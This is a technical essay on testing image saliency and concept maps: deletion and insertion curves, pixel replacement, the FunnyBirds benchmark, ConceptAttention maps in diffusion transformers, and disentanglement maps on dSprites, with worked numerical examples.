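The researcher computes the concept vector c once, from other images, and keeps it fixed. Masking the top M pixels of the concept's map should lower the concept score more than masking M random pixels, or the top M pixels of the label-free map or of another concept's map. It also helps to track the score for a second concept. If masking the top pixels for "smiling" lowers the "hat" score just as much, relative to each score's usual spread, the map may mark pixels that matter to the latent code in general.

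The ranking has to account for the signs in the map. For the score x1 − x2 and the image (1, 1), the correct gradient is (1, −1). If we rank by absolute value and mask both pixels, the score stays at 0 and the map appears useless. Masking only x1, which has the positive gradient, lowers the score by 1, and masking only x2 raises it by 1.

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) is a precedent for replacing the class probability in such tests. It measures how similar a detector's output on a partly covered image is to the detection that the map explains.

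### Deletion and insertion curves

The result depends on how many pixels we mask, so researchers usually mask them step by step and plot the score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such curves for classifiers. The deletion curve starts with the full image and removes the most important pixels first. If the map is good, the class probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

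For example, suppose four pixels contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a score of 10, and a removed pixel contributes nothing:

```
deletion, correct order     10, 6, 3, 1, 0     area = 0.375
deletion, reverse order     10, 9, 7, 4, 0     area = 0.625
insertion, correct order    0, 4, 7, 9, 10     area = 0.625
```

The areas are shares of the full rectangle, and random orders average 0.5. In this additive example, the insertion area is always 1 minus the deletion area, so the second curve adds no information. In a network that combines evidence in other ways, the two curves can lead to different conclusions. If either of two pixels is enough for a high score, restoring one raises the score, but removing only one has no effect.

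*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It presents deletion as the better measure because the first deletion steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image that may be far from the original.

Petsiuk and colleagues designed both curves to work without human annotations. The area under the curve is harder to interpret for a concept score than for a probability, which runs from 0 to 1, because a concept score can be negative and has no natural zero. One could rescale the concept score so that its average is 0 over images without the concept and 1 over images with it.

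### What to put in place of the removed pixels

Computers can't leave a hole in an image, so "removing" a pixel means giving it another value. The resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal in real photographs, and the network computes:

```
score  =  x1 + 10 · (x1 − x2)²
```

The second term is zero in every real photograph. But if both pixels are 1 and we paint pixel 2 black, the score jumps from 1 to 11. This makes pixel 2 look very important, although the whole change comes from the network's response to an impossible image.

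Petsiuk and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. If they restored an oval region on a plain background, a classifier might classify it as a balloon. For insertion, they reduced the problem by using a blurred background, which creates fewer sharp edges. For deletion, they used a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often infer the missing details of a small blurred region from what is left.

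Replacing highlighted pixels with a constant colour doesn't remove the evidence if it already has that colour, as when a black patch covers a black tail. Painting Brocki and Chung's black square black changes nothing, so a perfect map scores no better for marking it. The test then misses the same evidence as rectified gradient, and can't reveal that method's mistake unless it is repeated with a second colour.

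In the 2026 study of breast scans by Poolpol and colleagues, the replacement affected other methods as well as Grad-CAM. Their classifier was a transformer, a network that divides each image into patches and uses "attention" weights to combine information from them, so they could remove a patch from the attention calculation instead of painting over it. The table shows the average area under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

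| Order of removal | Painted black | Painted with the scan's darkest value | Painted white | Removed from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM seems slightly worse than a random order with black paint, but it is clearly better with attention masking. The "black" and "white" values lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think the unnatural images caused much of the drop in confidence. If almost any black patch lowers the network's confidence, it makes little difference which patches the map selects.

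The order of the two best methods also changes, but this is weaker evidence because their confidence intervals overlap in every column. Gradient Attention Rollout leads by 0.001 with black paint, Grad-CAM leads by 0.010 with white paint, and they tie with attention masking. Grad-CAM also did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), while Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of deletion (0.110 against 0.117). Both are among the better methods for this classifier, but these results don't establish which is best. The study covers only 116 test scans and one classifier, which was right 57% of the time.

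Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three possible diagnoses, which removed the information specific to each diagnosis. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, much closer to the random baseline of 0.512. Averaging a concept map with maps for other concepts would similarly test whether it is specific to its concept.

### Retraining and realistic infilling

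One remedy is to remove the top-ranked pixels from every image and train a new network on the altered images, so that the gaps are no longer new to it. Poolpol and colleagues cite a benchmark of this kind in which several methods did about as well as random rankings. Crabbé and van der Schaar retrained their digit autoencoder this way and found that reconstruction error was higher after removing the top-ranked pixels than after removing random ones.

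But a retrained network may not rely on the same pixels as the original. Suppose the original network recognizes red birds only by the wing. If we remove the wings and retrain, the new network can learn to use the back and do just as well, so the test suggests that the wing was unimportant. The test measures how well a network can learn without the removed pixels, not how much the original network relied on them. For a concept score, the researcher also has to recompute the concept vector after retraining, as after randomizing the encoder.

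Training the network on images with random gaps from the start avoids this, because the same network then provides both the map and the test results. However, the conclusions don't apply to a network trained earlier on complete images.

The other remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic, for example with an image generator. This keeps the image plausible but may restore the concept. If we remove the mouth from a smiling face, the raised cheeks and narrowed eyes still suggest a smile, and a good generator may draw a smiling mouth. The smile score would then hardly drop, even if the encoder had relied on the mouth. Filling the gap with an unsmiling mouth would be a more direct test, but we would have to check that the new mouth doesn't also change the person's apparent age or sex.

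A researcher can also repeat the test with several replacements to see whether the conclusion holds. Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx this way, using black, two kinds of random noise, blur and patches from other images. They report that ConEx did better than the other methods with every replacement, and that the differences between methods varied by less than 2%. So the choice of replacement doesn't always matter as much as it did for the breast scans.

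### Birds with removable parts

A program that draws its own images can remove an object cleanly by drawing the scene again without it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built the *FunnyBirds* dataset for this purpose, and Pahde and colleagues later adapted it for their concept vectors. The birds have 4 types of beak, 6 of wings, 4 of feet, 3 of eyes and 9 of tail, which give 2,592 combinations, 50 of which were chosen as classes. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects.

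The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak isn't new to the network. When a bird's remaining parts match several classes, the training treats all of those classes as equally correct. When the researchers removed all five parts, classification fell to chance, which confirms that the background doesn't reveal the class.

To score a map, Hesse and colleagues add up its values within each part. They call a part important if it has more than a certain share of the map's total. They then run six tests:

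- **Sufficient parts:** does the map mark a set of parts that is enough to identify the class?
- **Preservation:** does the prediction stay the same if only the important parts remain?
- **Deletion:** does the prediction change if the important parts disappear?
- **Distractibility:** does the map avoid parts and background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%?
- **Single deletion:** does the map rank the parts in the same order as the drops in the class score when each part is removed alone?
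- **Target sensitivity:** do maps for two other classes, each sharing two different parts with the bird, favour the right parts?

The first four tests make up a completeness score, the fifth measures correctness, and the sixth measures contrastivity. All scores run from 0 to 1. The program chooses the cut-off for important parts that best balances the first three tests against distractibility. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses this benchmark and tries cut-offs from 1% to 50%.

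The correctness score is the rank correlation ρ, rescaled as (1 + ρ)/2. Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes lowers the concept score by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If a map ranks them in that order but swaps the beak and wings, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the correctness score is 0.95. A map with no relation to the drops would score about 0.5, not 0.

Correctness was the weak point of all 24 combinations of network and method that Hesse and colleagues tested. The highest correctness score was 0.79, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58. Integrated gradients on ResNet-50 scored 0.86 for completeness and 0.98 for contrastivity but only 0.59 for correctness. Its maps usually highlighted the parts that mattered and distinguished between classes, but ranked the parts poorly. Using absolute values lowered its contrastivity from 0.98 to 0.86, perhaps because negative values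 help show which parts don't belong to a class.

The maps may not be the only reason for the poor correctness scores. Only 50 of the 2,592 combinations are in use, so a network can often identify a class from a few parts. Removing one part at a time can miss this overlapping evidence, as it did with masks. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

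The ranking of methods also depended on the network. Grad-CAM had the highest average across the three scores on VGG16 (0.86), but it averaged only 0.69 on ResNet-50. The dataset's cartoon birds are much simpler than photographs, and Hesse and colleagues recommend using natural images as well.

These tests concern class scores, but one could train a VAE on the same images and compute a concept vector for something like one type of wing. Removing each part in turn, rather than painting over its pixels, would show which parts the concept score depends on.

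### How ConEx fares

ConEx explains a classifier's prediction by combining maps for several concepts. A language model generates candidate visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a ready-made program outlines them in the training images. Elisha and colleagues keep attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's images and overlap enough with the object. They compute each concept vector from 100 outlined regions that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts.

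For a new image, the method multiplies each concept's map by the importance that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to the concept's features for the predicted class. It also blacks out the concept's region and uses the relative drop in the class probability as the concept's weight in the final sum. For example, if the probability is 0.8 for the full image, 0.2 with the beak blacked out and 0.6 with the wing blacked out, the beak's weight is 0.75 and the wing's is 0.25.

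The table compares ConEx with three other methods. The deletion and insertion results are for ResNet50 on ImageNet, as percentages. The last three columns are FunnyBirds scores, which for integrated gradients come from Hesse and colleagues:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 8.49 | 59.11 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
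| Integrated iterated attributions | 9.53 | 58.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.74 | 54.81 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.54 | 49.12 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

ConEx also had the best deletion and insertion scores on two other datasets and with two other networks. These consistent results suggest that the combined map finds regions that matter to the class. However, ConEx sets its weights by masking regions and measuring the class probability, much as the deletion test does, so it has an advantage over methods that use only gradients.

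The evidence that ConEx performs best on FunnyBirds is weaker. Elisha and colleagues compared it only with the five methods that had done best on deletion and insertion, so they left out integrated gradients. An earlier paper's figures for integrated gradients are higher than ConEx's on two of the three scores. The two papers' figures are only roughly comparable, since Grad-CAM's contrastivity on ResNet-50 was 0.78 in one and 0.68 in the other. ConEx also received the five bird parts as its concepts, which probably helps in tests that score maps part by part.

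None of these results shows that an individual concept's map is right. The final map could do well even if "yellow beak" and "black eye" had swapped names, as long as their regions and weights stayed the same. Elisha and colleagues also mask and reveal whole concepts in order of importance, but they again track the class probability. They say they couldn't fairly run the usual tests on Visual-TCAV's maps because a single concept isn't expected to explain a whole prediction. Tracking the concept score instead would remove this obstacle for both methods.

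### Encoders trained by contrast

Unlike SimCLR, supervised contrastive learning uses labels to pull together the codes of images from the same class and push apart those of different classes. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested whether this gives more faithful maps than ordinary classifier training. They trained each network five times, on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 50 ImageNet categories. They then added a single linear layer to the contrastive encoders to get class scores.

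This set-up is close to the concept-specific test. Each class score, before it is converted to a probability, is the dot product of the code and a list of weights, plus a constant, so the weights act as a concept vector.

They removed pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | 50 ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.37 | 0.17 |
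| Supervised contrastive loss | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Triplet loss | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The triplet loss compares an image with one from the same class and one from another class. It did better than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on the ImageNet categories, so the advantage doesn't extend to every kind of contrastive training.

The differences are much larger than the variation between training runs, but they may not come from the maps. Arrighi and colleagues point out that contrastive networks may handle altered images more reliably, so the maps from ordinary networks could be just as faithful but harder to test. The results also don't include a comparison with removing pixels in random order for each network. For the breast scans, the replacement alone shifted the random result by more than 0.15, so a difference of 0.10 between two networks is hard to interpret without that comparison.

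With the supervised contrastive loss, the maps were also less specific to their class on the ImageNet categories. Maps for two different classes in the same image had a structural similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.20 under ordinary training. Maps with a lower deletion area can therefore distinguish less well between outputs, which would be a disadvantage for anyone who wants separate maps for "smiling" and "wearing a hat".

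## Text concepts in image generators compared with object outlines

Image generators can also provide a separate map for each concept, because they already connect words with places in a picture. In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) make maps for words such as "cat" or "sky" inside a diffusion transformer, without extra training. The maps agree well with outlines that people drew, but this agreement can't show whether the marked patches make a cat appear in a generated picture.

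A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a written prompt. Diffusion transformers, such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), divide the noisy picture into patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch and each token of the prompt. These lists exchange information through attention. Every patch or token has a query, a key and a value. The dot products of its query with the keys determine how much it reads from each value:

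```
weight of item j  =  exp(query · key_j) / sum over all items k of exp(query · key_k)
output            =  weight_1 · value_1 + weight_2 · value_2 + ...
```

The first line is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. A cross-attention map shows the weights between one word and all the patches. Before ConceptAttention, researchers had used such maps to find the part of a generated picture that a word describes. In a diffusion transformer, this works only for words in the prompt, and adding a word to get its map would change the picture.

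### How ConceptAttention makes a map

1. The user lists some concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", and a text encoder turns each into a list of numbers.
2. At each layer, the network's existing weights for prompt tokens compute a query, a key and a value for each concept token.
3. The concept tokens read from the image patches and from each other. The patches and the prompt tokens ignore them, so the picture stays the same.
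4. The rest of the layer updates the concept tokens, again with the weights for prompt tokens, and passes them to the next layer.
5. The method takes the dot product of each patch's output with each concept's output and applies a softmax over the concepts.
6. It averages the resulting maps over several layers, which in the main experiments were the last 10 of 18.

The map therefore shows how well a word fits a patch compared with the other words on the list. Suppose a patch shows a lion, and its dot products are 5 with "lion", 3 with "tiger" and 0 with "grass". If the user lists only "tiger" and "grass", the patch gets 0.95 for "tiger". Adding "lion" lowers this to 0.12, although the picture has not changed.

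### Results on outlined photographs

Helbling and colleagues used ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 photographs from 445 categories, mostly with one central object. They also used 930 photographs from PascalVOC with one class of object, and a multi-class set of 1,449. They added noise to each photograph and ran it through Flux as if it were a half-finished picture. The concept list contained the object's name, which they treated as known, and fixed background words such as "grass". They counted patches with values above the map's average as the object.

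The table compares the results, as percentages, with those of the strongest alternatives. The IoU figures are means, and average precision measures how well the map ranks the pixels.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet IoU | ImageNet average precision | PascalVOC accuracy | PascalVOC IoU | PascalVOC average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention, Flux | 83.1 | 71.0 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 90.2 |
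| Attention in DINO, an image encoder trained without labels | 82.0 | 69.4 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 64.3 | 88.9 |
| DAAM, combined cross-attention maps from the generator SDXL | 78.5 | 64.6 | 88.8 | 72.8 | 56.0 | 88.3 |
| TransInterp, a map method for CLIP | 79.7 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 76.9 | 57.1 | 86.7 |
| Cross-attention, Flux | 74.9 | 59.9 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 54.8 | 89.1 |

On the multi-class photographs, each patch received the word with the highest score. ConceptAttention reached an IoU of 51%, compared with 38% for the CLIP-based method TextSpan, 27% for Flux's cross-attention and 11% for DAAM.

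Helbling and colleagues also changed parts of the method and repeated the ImageNet test:

| Version | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.1 | 71.0 |
| No softmax over concepts | 78.8 | 65.0 |
| Concepts read from patches only | 76.5 | 62.0 |
| Concepts read from each other only | 51.7 | 34.9 |
| Dot products of values instead of outputs | 45.8 | 29.7 |

If the concept tokens can't get information from the patches, accuracy falls to about 50%, which is what marking a random half of each image would give. A concept token therefore needs information from the particular photograph, unlike a difference of means, which is the same for every image. The map may work partly by finding some patches that fit "cat" and then marking other patches that resemble them.

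ConceptAttention's advantage over cross-attention depends on the generator. In *AnchorDiff*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) repeated the ImageNet comparison with two versions of Stable Diffusion. In SD3.5, ConceptAttention had an IoU of 72% and cross-attention 62%, but in SD3 the scores were 69% and 68%. They also measured 72% for DAAM with Stable Diffusion 2, where Helbling and colleagues had measured 48%, so the way a rival method is set up can affect its score more than the choice of method does.

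### What a high score supports

A high score is good evidence that Flux's internal numbers for a patch contain information about which object is there, in a form that a dot product can extract. Helbling and colleagues are right to call segmentation a natural way to assess this. ConceptAttention reuses the generator's own weights, whereas a program trained on outlines could learn to find objects by itself. Outlines also make it possible to compare networks as different as Flux, CLIP and DINO. The researchers acknowledge that outlines have limits, and show a dog whose outline includes a gap between its ears and body that their map leaves out.

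The ImageNet test is less informative about whether the map depends on the word. DINO's attention map doesn't use a word, yet its IoU was within two percentage points of ConceptAttention's. In Zhang and Zhang's comparison, a later version of DINO scored 73%, slightly above both ConceptAttention results. In a photograph with one central object, marking whatever stands out is enough to score well. A useful control would be to generate a map for "piano" on a photograph of a cat and check whether the map still highlights the cat.

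The multi-class test requires the map to distinguish words, but its objects are often easy to tell apart. Zhang and Zhang built a harder dataset of 1,272 images that show two or three similar objects, such as a lion, a tiger and a leopard. Of the brightness that ConceptAttention's maps placed on these objects, 33% fell on the wrong ones in SD3 and 26% in SD3.5. Removing the background words lowered ConceptAttention's IoU on ImageNet-Segmentation from 72% to 55% in SD3.5.

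AnchorDiff keeps only the brightest patch of a word's attention map, which lay inside the right object in about 90% of cases. It then spreads outwards to patches with similar attention patterns. In SD3.5, this reduced the misplaced brightness to 12% and raised the ImageNet IoU to 77%. But the word determines only the starting patch, and the shape comes from relations between patches, so the better outline is not evidence that the word influences all the patches inside it.

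Other successors use the maps to label pictures, and good labels are useful even if the maps have no causal meaning. *MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) feeds concept maps and other features from Flux into small trained networks that predict object classes, depth and the most prominent object. It uses words such as "near" and "far" for depth. *Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (Jun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of locating concepts to motion in video generators.

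### The concept token causes nothing in the image

ConceptAttention reads out a representation without affecting the picture. The image patches take no input from the concept token, so deleting the token leaves the picture exactly the same. A map for "cat" therefore can't show where the "cat" concept token shaped the picture.

The patches' own outputs affect the picture, but the network may not use the part of them that matches "cat". Suppose a patch's output is (2, 1), the concept's output is (1, 0), and all later calculations use only the second number. The dot product is 2, so the map could be bright at that patch, yet changing the first number would not change the picture. The benchmark can't detect this, and its photographs already contained the objects, so the generator did not determine their positions.

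Cross-attention maps have a better claim to show a cause because their weights are part of the calculation that produces the picture. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) explains that a cross-attention layer's output is an average of the prompt tokens' values, weighted by the map. In diffusion transformers, only the weights used to update image patches from words affect the picture directly. The Flux cross-attention maps in the table above show the weights used to update words from patches, which can affect the picture only through later calculations.

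Attention weights from image patches to words don't measure the words' importance, because a word's contribution also depends on the value the weight multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes 0.5. Information about a word can also reach the patches through other tokens. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in FLUX.2, 92% of the attention from patches to text goes to the fixed template around the prompt and 8% to the prompt's own words. If the template tokens carry meaning from the prompt, as the paper concludes, a map for "cat" alone misses much of the word's influence.

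A map can also be bright when the object is missing. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) shows an image generated from a prompt that mentions a cat and a frog. The image contains no frog, and the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant regions. When the method strengthens attention to "frog" during generation, the frog appears and its map marks the right place, which is some evidence that attention influences the content. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) finds that scattered attention maps early in generation predict missing or distorted objects, but this alone doesn't establish that the attention caused the failure.

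### Interventions during generation

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) tested whether the tokens that receive the most attention are necessary. They generated pictures for 553 prompts with SD3, found the most-attended token separately for each attention head and step, and blocked attention to it. In the middle layer they studied, this token received 9.5% of all attention on average. They kept the prompt and initial noise the same, so any difference came from blocking attention.

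When Wu and Summa blocked the top token in that layer, the measured match between picture and prompt changed by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). They had decided to treat changes below 0.002 as negligible. The pictures still changed visibly, about six times as much as when they blocked the same number of random tokens. So a token can receive a lot of attention and influence the picture's appearance without being necessary for the picture's content. But Wu and Summa chose tokens by total attention and did not test the map of a particular word.

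*Seg4Diff* (2025) blurred the attention weights from image patches to the prompt in selected layers of SD3, then regenerated the pictures. Blurring certain layers produced clear mismatches with the prompt, while blurring others changed little. The ninth layer, which the paper had identified as important for connecting text and image, also gave the best object outlines. This links good localisation to causal influence at the level of layers. But the blur affected all the words at once, and the only evidence is example pictures.

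The same study also replaced the whole prompt with padding. The attention maps of individual padding tokens still followed objects or their parts, so a token's map can outline an object neatly even if the token has no meaning.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, came closer to the test that a concept map needs. They trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator, to find directions in its internal numbers. They could then add or subtract a direction at chosen positions while the network generated a picture:

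```
new update at position (i, j)  =  old update + strength at (i, j) × direction
```

In one case, researchers generated a pig and a bunny from the same noise, using prompts that differed only in the animal. They subtracted some of the bunny's features, added some of the pig's, and got an animal with traits of both. Across 296 pairs of prompts, transferring features gave finer control than transferring single neurons or all the internal numbers at once. The features therefore influence the picture. However, a separate segmentation program chose where to make the changes, so the experiment doesn't test whether a saliency map would have found those positions.

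How a feature changes an image matters as well as where. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) found pairs of features that responded to nearly the same regions of the same photographs. The researchers weakened and strengthened each feature and turned the results back into pictures. In one pair, one feature controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was. They also asked GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, to predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more strongly. Adding the edited pictures to examples of strong activation improved the model's accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons and lowered it by 3.3 points in the other. The features came from image encoders, and a separate decoder produced the pictures, so the visible changes partly depend on that decoder.

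Other interventions do not use the map's positions. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) erases or amplifies a concept by disabling parts of the network. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) changes the prompt partway through generation to find out when a concept becomes fixed, and uses cross-attention maps only as illustrations. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) blocks attention to a reference picture in FLUX.2 and copies the text tokens' activations from one run into another.

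### How to test a ConceptAttention map

None of these studies edits the patches that a ConceptAttention map marks for a word. One could generate a cat on a lawn, remove the part of each marked patch's output that points in the direction of "cat", and let the generation continue:

```
patch output        o                =  (2, 1)
concept direction   c                =  (1, 0)
edited output       o − (o · c) · c  =  (0, 1)
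```

The edit sets the dot product with "cat" to zero, so the map must dim at this patch whether or not the edit affects the image. To test whether it does, a separate detector, or people who don't know which edit was made, should judge whether the cat is still in the finished picture.

One control is to remove the same direction from an equal number of unmarked patches, which would test the map's positions. A second, essential control is to change the marked patches by the same amount in a random direction. Those patches become the part of the picture with the cat, so a damaging enough change in any direction would ruin the cat. If the random change leaves a recognisable cat but removing the "cat" direction turns it into grass or another animal, the marked representation very likely influences the content.

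If the cat still appears in the image after the edit, the result is harder to interpret, because the network could have restored what the edit removed. The prompt still contains "cat", and the patches take information from it again in later layers and steps. Repeating the edit at every layer and step would make this less likely, but it would also move the network further from its normal operation, making the random-direction control even more important.

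## Generating factors that share the same pixels

People can't outline a cat's size or position in a photograph as they can the cat itself. Program-drawn images seem to provide ideal ground truth for such properties, because the experimenter knows the factors that generated each image. Crabbé and van der Schaar, who measured how far masking shifts a latent code, also used such images to study maps for individual numbers in the code.

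*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 small computer-generated images, each showing a white square, ellipse or heart. The shapes vary in size (6 values), orientation (40 values), and horizontal and vertical position (32 values each). Every combination of shape, size, orientation and position occurs exactly once.

Researchers use dSprites to test for disentanglement. In a disentangled code, each number, or latent unit, changes with one factor and stays the same when the others change. Two variants of the VAE encourage this by multiplying a penalty in its objective by a number β. The β-VAE multiplies the whole penalty, and the TC-VAE multiplies only the part that penalizes statistical dependence between the units. With β = 1, both have the same objective as an ordinary VAE.

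A map for one unit is a concept saliency map whose concept vector has a 1 for that unit and a 0 for every other unit. If one unit varies with size and another with position, it seems their maps should show where in the image the encoder detects each factor.

### Maps from 240 autoencoders

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 VAEs with six latent units on dSprites and 120 with three on handwritten digits. For each dataset, they trained 20 VAEs of each of the two variants at each β value (1, 5 and 10). They made the maps with Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients between a black image and the real one and multiplies each pixel's average by its value. Then they computed the correlation between each pair of units' maps and averaged it over all pairs.

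If stronger disentanglement made the units respond to different parts of the image, this correlation should fall as β rises. It barely fell for the digits, where the rank correlation between β and the similarity of the maps was −0.15, and it rose for dSprites, where the rank correlation was 0.43. With 120 models, chance alone typically produces a coefficient of about 0.09 in either direction, so the digits result could be due to chance, but the dSprites result is unlikely to be.

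They also looked at maps from the model with the least correlated maps on each dataset. For dSprites, this was a TC-VAE with β = 1, the weakest setting. Even these maps were erratic:

- One unit in the digit model had a strong map for one image and almost none for a similar image.
- One unit in the dSprites model highlighted the inside of a square in one image and only the edges of a square in another.
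- Several units often highlighted the same part of an image.

Some of the overlap comes from the multiplication in Gradient SHAP, which removes black pixels from the maps. All six maps must therefore lie inside the white shape, even though a black pixel just outside it could also reveal the shape's size. The multiplication has this effect at every β, so it doesn't explain why the correlation rose.

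The correlation is also a questionable measure because it depends on the signs of the maps. Suppose three units have the maps m, m and −m. The correlations between them are 1, −1 and −1, which average −0.33. If we reverse the sign of the third unit and let the decoder reverse it back, the VAE works as before, but the average correlation becomes 1. Correlating the absolute values of the maps would avoid this.

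A second measure gave a more favourable result. For each pixel, Crabbé and van der Schaar calculated each unit's share of the total absolute importance, and then the entropy of these shares, which is zero if only one unit responds to the pixel. Entropy fell as β rose, with rank correlations of −0.56 for the digits and −0.76 for dSprites, so each pixel's importance was concentrated in fewer units. Entropy stayed fairly close to its maximum, though, so several units still responded to each pixel.

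The correlation and the entropy can disagree when one unit's map is much fainter than another's. For the maps (4, 4, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the correlation is 1, but the two units' shares at the first pixel are 80% and 20%. The entropy there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for equal shares. A nearly inactive unit can therefore lower the entropy without any unit specializing in a region.

β is only a rough guide to how disentangled a model is. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets and scored them against the known factors. The method and its strength setting together explained 59% of the variation in the scores, and the random starting point of training explained the rest. Crabbé and van der Schaar's results therefore show how the maps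 change as β rises, but not how they change as disentanglement improves. Testing that would require scoring each of the 120 dSprites models for disentanglement and comparing the scores with the maps.

### A bar with two ends

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the dSprites result by noting that an encoder can infer both the position and the size of a shape from its edges. The saliency maps for two units may therefore highlight the same edges even if each unit encodes only one factor.

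A white bar in a row of black pixels shows this exactly. The bar's left end covers a fraction L of one pixel, its right end covers a fraction R of another, and the pixels between them are completely white. The fractions are also the brightness of the two end pixels. Leaving out the constant width of the middle part, an ideal encoder has these two units:

```
position  =  (R − L)/2      gradient for (L, R)  =  (−1/2, 1/2)
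width     =  R + L          gradient for (L, R)  =  (1, 1)
```

Moving the bar changes only the first unit, and widening it changes only the second:

| Bar | L | R | Position unit | Width unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Moved right by 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Widened by 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

Although the units are perfectly disentangled, both maps become (1, 1) if we take absolute values and rescale each map so that its brightest pixel is 1. Only the signs distinguished them. The end pixels have opposite signs for position, because moving the bar darkens one and brightens the other, but the same sign for width.

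Setting negative values to zero doesn't help. The position map becomes (0, 1/2) and marks only the right end, although the left end matters just as much. If the unit's value happened to increase with leftward movement instead, the map would mark only the left end.

### Concepts without a region

Even if we know that a bar is 1.2 pixels wide, we don't know which pixels a map for "width" should mark. One person might outline both ends, and another the whole bar, so an overlap test for a concept like width is undefined until somebody chooses a region. If we choose the ends, the maps for position and width both get a perfect overlap score, even if we swap their names.

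Masking can also mislead. Blacking out both ends of the original bar leaves the position unit at 0 because the two effects cancel, as they did for the score x1 − x2.

The drawing program does allow another test. Moving the bar right by one unit would change (L, R) at a rate of (−1, 1), and widening it by one unit would change them at a rate of (1/2, 1/2). Multiplying these changes by the gradients shows how each unit responds to each factor:

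```
position unit, bar moves     (−1/2)(−1) + (1/2)(1)     =  1
position unit, bar widens    (−1/2)(1/2) + (1/2)(1/2)  =  0
width unit, bar moves        (1)(−1) + (1)(1)          =  0
width unit, bar widens       (1)(1/2) + (1)(1/2)       =  1
```

This is a good test of whether a unit follows one factor, and it uses the signs that are lost in an absolute map. It doesn't validate the map pixel by pixel, because a background pixel that never changes when the bar moves or widens could have any gradient without changing these four results.

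Some factors affect separate parts of the image. Shapes3D, another set of program-drawn images, varies the colours of the wall and the floor, which occupy different areas, but it also varies the shape and size of a single object. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) shows attention maps for the latent units of an image generator trained on Shapes3D, and presents them as showing which parts of the image each unit uses. Such a map could distinguish a wall-colour unit from a floor-colour unit, but would be much less useful for telling shape from size.

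*Explaining in Style* (2021) makes the same criticism of heatmaps in general, that they can't explain attributes such as size and colour well because these have no particular location. It instead proposes showing viewers images edited to change one attribute, along with the resulting change in a classifier's output. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) changes one latent unit at a time and measures which features of the decoder's output change. This tests the decoder, so a more direct test for a map of the encoder is to change the factor in the drawing program and run the encoder again.

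### Forcing the maps apart

One can also train a VAE so that its units have separate maps. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, made a Grad-CAM-style map for each unit and added a penalty for overlap between two maps A and B:

```
penalty  =  2 × (sum over pixels of the smaller of A and B) / (sum of A + sum of B)
```

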